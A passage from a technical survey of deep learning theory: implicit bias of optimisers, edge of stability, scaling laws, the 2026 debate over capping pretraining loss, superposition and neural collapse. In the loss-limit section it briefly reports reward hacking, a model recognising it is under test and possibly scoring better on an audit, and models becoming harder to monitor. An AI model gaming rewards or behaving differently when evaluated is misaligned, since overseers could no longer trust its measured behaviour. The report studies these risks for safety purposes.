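where K is now the n-by-n table of kernel values between training examples. Some patterns of error (the eigenvectors of K) keep their shape and only shrink. A pattern that K multiplies by κ shrinks as exp(−κt), so the network quickly learns the patterns with large κ and may take very long over the rest. At the end, the prediction for a new input is the network's initial output plus a weighted sum of kernel values between that input and the training examples. This is the kernel regression whose average test error theorists can predict.

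A network with one hidden layer of m neurons, whose summed output is divided by √m, shows why very wide networks follow this approximation. Each neuron has a gradient of order 1/√m, so its weights need to move only about that far. This movement changes the neuron's contribution to the output by order 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and the m changes add up to order 1. In this lazy regime, the output changes substantially while every neuron, and with it the hidden representation, hardly changes.

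When the representations are frozen, no layer learns anything from the data that later layers can build on. This supports He and Su's complaint about depth.

However, this is only one way of making a network infinitely wide. If we divide the summed output by m instead of √m, movements of order 1/√m hardly affect the output, so the neurons have to move by order 1 to fit the data. Their representations then change substantially, in what theorists call the "rich" regime. Simon and colleagues show the difference in a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the loss fell, and the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

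He and Su's objection therefore applies to the lazy limit, not to infinite-width theory as a whole. Theorists have also taken the depth of residual networks to infinity, and that limit also depends on the scaling. If each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/depth, the representation changes smoothly from layer to layer. If it shrinks as 1/√depth, the representation moves more like a randomly drifting particle. Simon and colleagues report that the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic architectures.

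The rich regime is much harder to solve, however. Exact results exist for particular cases, such as targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, where networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods. But no result is yet as general as the kernel formula. The lazy limit may also be useful in practice, since recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) stays close to the linear approximation.

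### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, but real training takes larger ones, and their size introduces another bias. This bias depends on sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in its steepest-curving direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). For the loss ½sw², where s is the curvature, a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the factor is −0.5, so w crosses the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. If s is 25, the factor is −1.5, and w moves farther away with each step. The threshold is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

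When researchers train typical networks by gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern they call the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues show this pattern in three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates, and the sharpness levels off at the predicted value each time. The weights oscillate along the steep direction without diverging, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. As the oscillations grow, they push the weights towards flatter regions, which damps the oscillations again.

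The learning rate can therefore affect both the speed of training and the solution it reaches. A rate of 0.01 allows a sharpness of up to about 200, while a rate of 0.1 allows only about 20, so two runs that both fit the data can end at different solutions. Simon and colleagues review work that accurately models the full training path as gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature. It is less clear why sharpness rises. There are proofs for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

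Many researchers have hoped that this bias explains generalization. If the loss is flat around a solution, small differences between the training data and new data should increase the loss less. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), using networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and fine-tuned image and language models. They used versions of sharpness that adjust for the size of the weights, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its ordinary sharpness without changing its outputs. Sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes accompanied better generalization and sometimes worse. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on out-of-distribution data. Sharpness is therefore useful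 for predicting how the weights will move, but not for choosing between trained networks.

### Adam, Muon and the choice of optimiser

Few large models are trained with plain gradient descent. Adam has been the most common choice for years. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes a newer method, Muon, as one of the new defaults. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix can be split into separate input-to-output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the strengths in its update to about 1, so weak directions move as far as strong ones.

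Each method is close to steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, but the methods measure size differently. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that steepest descent on a homogeneous network tends towards KKT points of a margin problem that uses the same measure. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this result to Adam and Muon, including their running averages.

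| Method | Measure of the weights' size in its margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squares |
| Adam | Largest single weight |
| Muon | Largest singular value in any layer |

In the example with two weights, a method that moves both weights by the same amount would keep w₂/w₁ at 1, whereas gradient descent moves the ratio toward ½. Both directions, and all those between them, are equally good by Adam's measure. A margin problem can therefore have many solutions, and we cannot always predict from the measure which one training will reach.

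Gronich and Vardi assume that the network is smooth, the learning rate decays and the direction of the weights converges. They checked the result by training small networks to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent with normalized steps achieved the largest margin by its own measure, Muon by its own, and Adam and a close relative by theirs. The experiment confirms that the choice of optimiser changes the solution, but it does not show that any of these margins is better for test error.

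The theorems' conclusions also depend on details of the code. To save time, Muon approximates the equalizing step with a few rounds of a polynomial formula, and it adds a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with these two features Muon maximizes the same margin as gradient descent when a linear model is trained on separable data. As the loss goes to zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, which makes the update nearly proportional to the gradient. In their simplest example, gradient descent ends with two weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and ideal Muon ends with equal weights, but the practical version of Muon drifted to 2 to 1. Without the constant, but with the usual five rounds, the ratio lies between 0.56 and 0.75, which maximizes neither margin.

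Gronich and Vardi leave out the corresponding constant in Adam because it is usually negligible during real training. Keeping the constant and leaving it out are both reasonable, because the two papers address different questions. If training continued indefinitely, the constant's effect would eventually dominate. A real run stops long before that, so its result may be closer to that of the idealized version without the constant, or may resemble neither limit.

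### Which bias is better depends on the data

Some recent experiments do connect the optimiser to test performance, but their results differ on which optimiser is best. *The Rich and the Simple (2025)* compares Adam and gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks trained on artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions was a disadvantage here. It produced a straight boundary with a needlessly small margin, while Adam produced a curved boundary that was closer to the best possible one and had higher test accuracy.

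Dragutinović and colleagues built a task in which the same preference helps. Seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, seven output channels each have their own decoder, and all the data passes through one shared layer. The network trains on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel and is tested on the other 35. Stochastic gradient descent and a simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained by gradient descent also gave correct answers for the unseen combinations, while the one trained by simplified Muon had memorized the training combinations and did poorly on the rest. The shared layer used about four directions after gradient descent, one for each number, and many more after simplified Muon.

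They attribute this to the order in which networks learn patterns. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same pace. In the routing task, learning the stronger patterns first seems to favour the solution that all the sources can share.

In another experiment from the same paper, changing the brightness of one pixel per image was enough to reverse which optimizer did better. The networks were trained on MNIST digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied mainly on the shape of the digit and did better than Muon. When it was bright, the pixel became the stronger pattern, gradient descent concentrated on it, and Muon did better.

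Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, found a similar reversal without changing the strength of the signal or the shortcuts in their data. Each example was a matrix that combined a signal shared by its class with its own random "shortcut", which helps a model memorize that example but is useless for new ones. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of being mislabeled. When all the shortcuts shared a direction, idealized Muon classified new examples almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than guessing. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better. In both cases, both methods fitted every training label after one step.

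Their analysis also shows that the advice to keep training does not always hold. A single step of idealized Muon can fit all the wrong labels and still generalize well, but further training moves towards a substantially worse solution. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Soudry and colleagues, however, later training helped. The solution an optimiser approaches in the long run can therefore be better or worse than the ones it reaches earlier.

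### Finding good networks without an optimiser

These experiments use tasks designed to bring out differences between optimisers. On ordinary data, the choice of optimiser may matter much less. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) tested this by removing the optimiser. Its "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random, and repeats this until a network classifies every training example correctly. The method uses no gradients and follows no path through the space of weights, so none of the biases discussed so far apply. On small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new data as those trained by stochastic gradient descent.

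Mingard and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They estimated how often stochastic gradient descent arrives at a particular function, and how often the same function appears among randomly weighted networks that fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated strongly, and both were higher for functions with low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that random sampling predicts most of what training selects, with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings.

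If good solutions are this common among the networks that fit the training data, a theory based only on the optimiser leaves out the main cause of good generalization. Bad networks must exist, such as one that fits the correct half of the photographs and gets everything else wrong, but they would be very rare. This is also consistent with Wilson's argument that a soft preference for simple functions is enough to explain good generalization, wherever the preference comes from.

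But the sampling evidence is limited to small problems, because guess and check takes too many attempts on large ones. If each guess were a series of coin tosses, fitting 30 images in two classes would take about a billion attempts on average, and each additional image would double that number. Random networks do better than coin tosses on real images, but the method still cannot fit all of CIFAR-10, let alone ImageNet. The optimiser may matter more at that scale.

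The optimiser can still matter when average accuracy is similar. In the routing task, two optimisers fitted the same data with the same architecture, but only one found a solution that worked on new combinations. He and Su's two 20-layer networks likewise differed only in the training procedure, and one did better on new images. The most plausible reading is that the architecture and the data make good solutions common, and the training method then selects among them, with effects that range from negligible to decisive depending on the task. Random sampling also favours some functions, because they correspond to far more settings of the weights than others do. The number of settings that produce a given function depends on how the layers combine, which the margin and sharpness measurements don't describe.

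## Loss as a measure of large language models

Most of the margin theorems assume a network that gets every training example right. They don't apply to large language models, which can't always predict the next word because the same text can continue in many ways. Developers of language models instead rely mainly on the loss, which falls in a regular way as models grow. Since November 2026, the two leading American laboratories have argued publicly about how much can be learned from it.

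### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty is cross-entropy, as in Ho's digit classifier. If the logarithm is to base 2, the penalty is in bits. Here are two imaginary models reading the same four tokens:

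| Actual next token | Probability, model A | Bits | Probability, model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| chased | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | | 1.75 |

The average is the loss, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Model A has a perplexity of 4, and model B has a perplexity of about 3.4. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Laboratories often publish log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. They usually measure it on text kept out of training, so "pretraining loss" in this debate is closer to a test measurement than to training loss.

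Prediction is also a form of compression. An ideal code could store the four tokens in 8 bits using model A's probabilities, and in 7 using model B's. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data. The compressed object here is the text, whereas in Wilson's error bounds it was the model itself. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* points out that the measurement works for any model that predicts the next token, whatever its architecture. It is therefore exterior in the strictest sense.

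Perplexity depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token with probability 1/64, while another splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both have a total loss of 6 bits on the word, but their perplexities are 64 and 4. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference, giving half a bit per byte for both models. The choice of test text is harder to correct for. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object in *Paloma* that a single perplexity figure usually covers many kinds of text, and they built a benchmark that measures 546 domains separately. Two models with the same average perplexity could do well on different domains.

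### What scaling laws fit and what they extrapolate

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, provided that the other two are not in short supply. For parameters the exponent was about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Their formula predicts that the loss approaches zero as the model grows, so it must fail at some size, because real text is not perfectly predictable.

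Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and chose the five constants that best fitted the losses: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Predictions outside the range of those runs are extrapolations. The researchers used the fitted formula to argue that DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, was too big for the amount of data it was trained on, and they trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same amount of computation as Gopher.

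| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it on most benchmarks. The 2020 study recommended spending most additional computation on larger models, while the 2022 study recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. Each recommendation was based on smooth curves that fitted that study's data well.

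The constants are also less certain than the smooth curves suggest. If β is 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the published data and found β near 0.37, at which halving the term would take fewer than seven times as many.

A scaling law also holds only for one training recipe. If researchers improve the data or the algorithm, the curve moves, and the formula can't predict when those improvements will come. It doesn't predict abilities either. When OpenAI published its losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

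### The 2026 record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's base models (models after pretraining only), going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the models' loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

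If a laboratory multiplied its models' parameters and training data by the same factors every year, a scaling law with a floor would predict a smaller drop in loss each year, not this acceleration. But the law does not include time, so a sudden jump in resources, a better training recipe or a change in the measurement could each change the yearly trend.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for the most ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing capacity. The timing fits, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim that it is definitely right.

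*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also gives reasons to doubt the measurement: OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the figures may not correct for this, and the sample of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, which the post describes as possible but unlikely.

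Anthropic's figures give a partial check, because they come from another company and other data. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 listed them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November the best unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.04 a year since April. Anthropic's pace on this measure therefore roughly doubled, but only if the unreleased model is counted. This makes it more likely that some of OpenAI's factor of seven comes from OpenAI's own history rather than from a general change in how well pretraining works.

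The acceleration also did not fully carry over to measured abilities. METR found no comparable change in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

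### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki published the record to support a proposal that each laboratory commit not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of common limits. The case for using loss is that it summarises broad ability in one number and keeps falling after models have reached the top of ordinary benchmarks. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Laboratories can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. That stage may bring risks of its own.

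Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. He considers it a much better guide to capability than computation, because better algorithms now let a laboratory reach the frontier with less computation. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is the threshold in several American AI laws.

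The main limitation of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and 机器之心 reports them alongside the losses. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
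| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points to the gap between GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but have similar losses, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* concludes from this that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining.

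Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each would worsen the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, but it can be arbitrarily capable.

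The remaining objection is that if pretraining hits a ceiling, laboratories will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic offers preliminary evidence for this from a comparison of four models that went through later training together. In an automated audit, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. The largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss are harder to monitor because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

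Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning. It would add capability scores measured after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Do models with equal loss perform equally?

The scores in the table of OpenAI and Claude models all come from models that had further training, so they don't settle how much can be learned about a base model from its loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained base models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks at many points during training. When they plotted task performance against loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a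 large one that had reached the same loss sooner. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, which was the same for all three sizes.

Comparisons across companies are less controlled but give similar results. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well about 30 public models compress text with their average scores on 12 benchmarks. The relationship was close to linear.

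In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that language models with the same loss can differ in how well they perform on later tasks. They studied models that fill in missing words, partly on artificial languages simple enough for the lowest possible loss to be known. Training a model further after it had reached that minimum still improved its performance on later tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and changing the training algorithm also made a difference. The better models lay in flatter regions of the loss, so implicit bias matters for language models too.

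These findings are compatible. Du and colleagues varied little besides model size and training time, and their models were still far from the lowest possible loss, so a difference in loss reflected a difference in what the models had learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues deliberately studied models near the lowest possible loss, where loss could no longer distinguish between them. Frontier models still have room to improve, as the 2026 figures show, so Du and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for base models that share a training recipe.

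Ivanov estimates how much of the progress in finished models does not show up in the loss. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for the tokenizer. Together, these account for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) did not show up in the loss. The results were similar whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. This helps to answer another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's measurements on code make recent models look better than they are because those models train on more code.

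If the estimate carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would carry over. Under a cap, laboratories would put all their effort into the later stages, and we can't tell from past data how much more they would gain from those stages.

### Why loss might follow a power law

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people also found by measurement before anyone could derive them, and list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. Some explanations use only factors outside the network. For example, Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the exponent from the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*,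 explain the law through the network's internal representations.

A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. If a feature is anything that helps prediction, such as the topic or the next word itself, then text has far more than m features worth representing. A model could give m features a dimension each and ignore the rest, or it could give every feature its own direction and let the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes some interference, but it does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

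Liu, Liu and Gore studied this in a small network that squeezes a long list of features x into m numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i is the direction for feature i. When feature j is present with strength x_j, it adds (W_i·W_j)x_j to the network's estimate of feature i before the ReLU. Ideally this term would be zero whenever i and j differ, but at most m directions can all be at right angles in m dimensions.

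Weight decay, a setting that shrinks or grows the weights during training, controlled the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network keeps only the m most common features, and its loss is roughly the total frequency of the features it drops. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, that total shrinks roughly as 1/m^(a−1). So with little superposition, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies in the data do, and their exponent determines the exponent of the loss.

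With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from the overlaps between their directions. In a network of width m, the squared components of a vector of length 1 along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves both the average squared overlap and the loss. This holds for a broad range of feature frequencies, which would explain why different models trained on different text show such similar scaling laws.

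To test this on real models, they took the matrix that turns the last representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and treated each token as a feature. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768. Across four families of open models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen), every token had its own direction, and the squared overlaps between directions shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell approximately as 1/m^0.9, close to the predicted exponent of 1. The Chinchilla results also fit, because the number of parameters in those models grows roughly as m^2.5, so an exponent of 0.34 for parameters corresponds to about 0.85 for width.

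The agreement is good for such a simple theory, and the overlaps can't be measured from a curve of loss against size. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody changed the overlap in a large model while holding everything else fixed. The vocabulary matrix also contains only the features that are easiest to identify. However, the theory makes the risky prediction that the power law should break down once a model is wide enough to give every feature its own dimension.

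It also does not account for depth. The 2020 scaling study compared a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 with one that had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. They had similar numbers of parameters, and their losses were within 3% of each other. If only width mattered, the wider network should have had a clearly lower loss, because its overlaps would be 2.7 times smaller. The other network's 42 extra layers must have made up for most of that advantage.

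Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that part of the loss also falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and they think averaging is the likely reason. If many layers make similar corrections to the representation with independent errors, the mean squared error of the average correction is inversely proportional to the number of layers. Such a model uses its depth inefficiently, because extra layers refine an estimate instead of building on each other's results. Measuring the prediction at each layer can help distinguish averaging from step-by-step construction, which the total loss cannot do.

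## The geometry of the last layer

The last hidden layer is the easiest place to start measuring what a network's layers contribute. If h is this layer's representation of an image, the network's score for class k is w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant for that class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported neural collapse, in which h and w_k converge to the same simple arrangement in very different networks.

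### After the last training mistake

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three types of image network, seven standard data sets and many learning rates. For each of the 21 combinations of network type and data set, they studied the network with the lowest final test error. Every class had the same number of training images. They continued training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on these images, and they call this period the terminal phase. Because some of the data sets contain wrong labels, they counted this phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet) instead of 100%. Four things then happened, each with a measurement that would be zero if the collapse were complete.

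| What happens | How Papyan and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|
| The representations of each class gather at their mean | Spread within classes relative to the spread of the class means |
| The class means become symmetric | Variation in their lengths, and distance of their pairwise cosines from −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes |
| Each w_k lines up with the mean of class k | Squared distance between the weights and the means, after rescaling both |
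| The network picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of test images on which the network disagrees with this rule |

The formula for the relative spread is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

where Σ_W is the covariance of the representations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which serves as a way of dividing by a matrix. If two classes have their means at −1 and 1 on a line, and their examples typically lie 0.1 from the mean, the variance within classes is 0.01 and the variance of the means is 1. The formula then gives 0.005.

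Papyan and colleagues proved that once the representations have gathered at symmetric means, the other two changes, the alignment with w_k and the nearest-mean rule, follow if the final layer is the maximum-margin classifier for those representations. Gradient descent approaches this classifier when the representations are fixed.

### The angles between classes

The symmetry appears after centring, which means subtracting the average of all the class means from each one. The centred means therefore add up to zero. Suppose that we scale them to length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is also zero, and multiplying it out gives K terms equal to 1 and K(K−1) terms equal to c:

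K + K(K−1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K−1)

The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors can't be negative, so the average cosine between pairs of them is at least −1/(K−1). No arrangement can therefore make the cosine of every pair lower than this.

| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance between means of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 2.00 |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | 1.73 |
| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° | 1.63 |
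| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | −1/999 | 90.1° | 1.41 |

Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is a regular simplex, which papers on neural collapse call a simplex equiangular tight frame. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, the means are almost at right angles to each other.

Papyan and colleagues also asked which arrangement of class means an ideal designer would choose. They assumed that each representation is its class mean plus a little random noise, and that no mean is longer than 1. As the noise shrinks, the simplex gives the lowest chance of confusing two classes. This suggests that the simplex is desirable, but it doesn't explain why training should produce it.

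### Why the loss favours a simplex

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a drastic simplification: ignore every layer below the last hidden one and let training choose the representations directly, as if they were weights. The usual justification is that a large network can produce almost any representation it needs. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version close to ordinary training. It has n examples in each of K classes, and it minimises

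average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where W contains all the w_k, H contains all the representations, and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The last three terms are the weight-decay penalties. Zhu and colleagues proved that every solution with the lowest possible total is a simplex, if each representation has at least K numbers. They did this by finding a lower bound on the total and working out when a solution reaches it. The argument can be sketched in a few steps.

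When W and b are fixed, the best representation of an example depends only on its class, because nothing else about the example affects its loss. The squared penalty makes this best representation unique. All n examples of a class therefore get the same representation, h_k, and the spread within classes is zero.

The cross-entropy for class k depends on the leads of the correct class, (w_k − w_j)·h_k, over each wrong class j. It equals log(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), with the sum running over the wrong classes. Because this function is convex, a large lead over one class doesn't make up for a small lead over another. If m is the average of all the leads, the average loss is at least

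log(1 + (K−1) exp(−m))

and it reaches this value only if all the leads are equal. The constants b_k cancel out of m, so they can't improve the bound. The average lead is

m = [h_1·(w_1 − w̄) + … + h_K·(w_K − w̄)] / (K−1)

where w̄ is the average of the w_k. For given sizes of W and H, m is largest when w̄ is zero and each h_k is the same multiple of w_k. This is the alignment that Papyan and colleagues measured.

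Now put the conditions together. The lead of class k over class j is proportional to ‖w_k‖² − w_j·w_k, and the lead of j over k is proportional to ‖w_j‖² − w_j·w_k. If these are equal, w_k and w_j have the same length. If the leads are equal for every pair, all the angles are the same too, and since the vectors add up to zero, the cosine must be −1/(K−1). (An extremely strong penalty would shrink everything to zero instead.)

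A small example shows how much the angles matter. It has three classes, and each h_k equals w_k. All the vectors have a squared length of 4, so the penalty is the same in every row.

| Angles between the three classes | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 120°, 120°, 120° | 0.005 |
| 90°, 135°, 135° | 0.014 |
| 90°, 90°, 90° | 0.036 |

Three vectors at right angles are also symmetric, but they share a component. It raises all three scores equally, so it adds to the penalty without helping to separate the classes.

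The penalty has to apply to both the representations and the final weights. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that otherwise the final weights can shrink while the representations grow, which lowers the penalty without changing the scores. The loss can then approach zero without any collapse. In practice, training doesn't penalize the representations directly, but weight decay on the earlier layers limits their size. When Zhu and colleagues replaced ordinary weight decay with a direct penalty in an 18-layer residual network, the network still collapsed, and its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.92%, compared with 78.42% under ordinary weight decay.

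They also proved that if the representations in this model have more than K numbers, every point with zero gradient is either a simplex solution or a saddle, from which the loss can still fall in some direction. The choice of optimiser should therefore matter little for the collapse, and in their experiments stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS (a method that also estimates curvature) all produced it. Since the final arrangement is known in advance, they could fix the last layer as a simplex from the start without losing accuracy.

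### Putting the other layers back

The simplified model does not include the images themselves. It would give two photographs labelled as cats the same representation however different they were, even if one of the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in real networks by training on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where networks wide enough to memorise the labels also collapsed. Such networks do no better than guessing on new images, so a network can collapse without learning anything useful about the classes.

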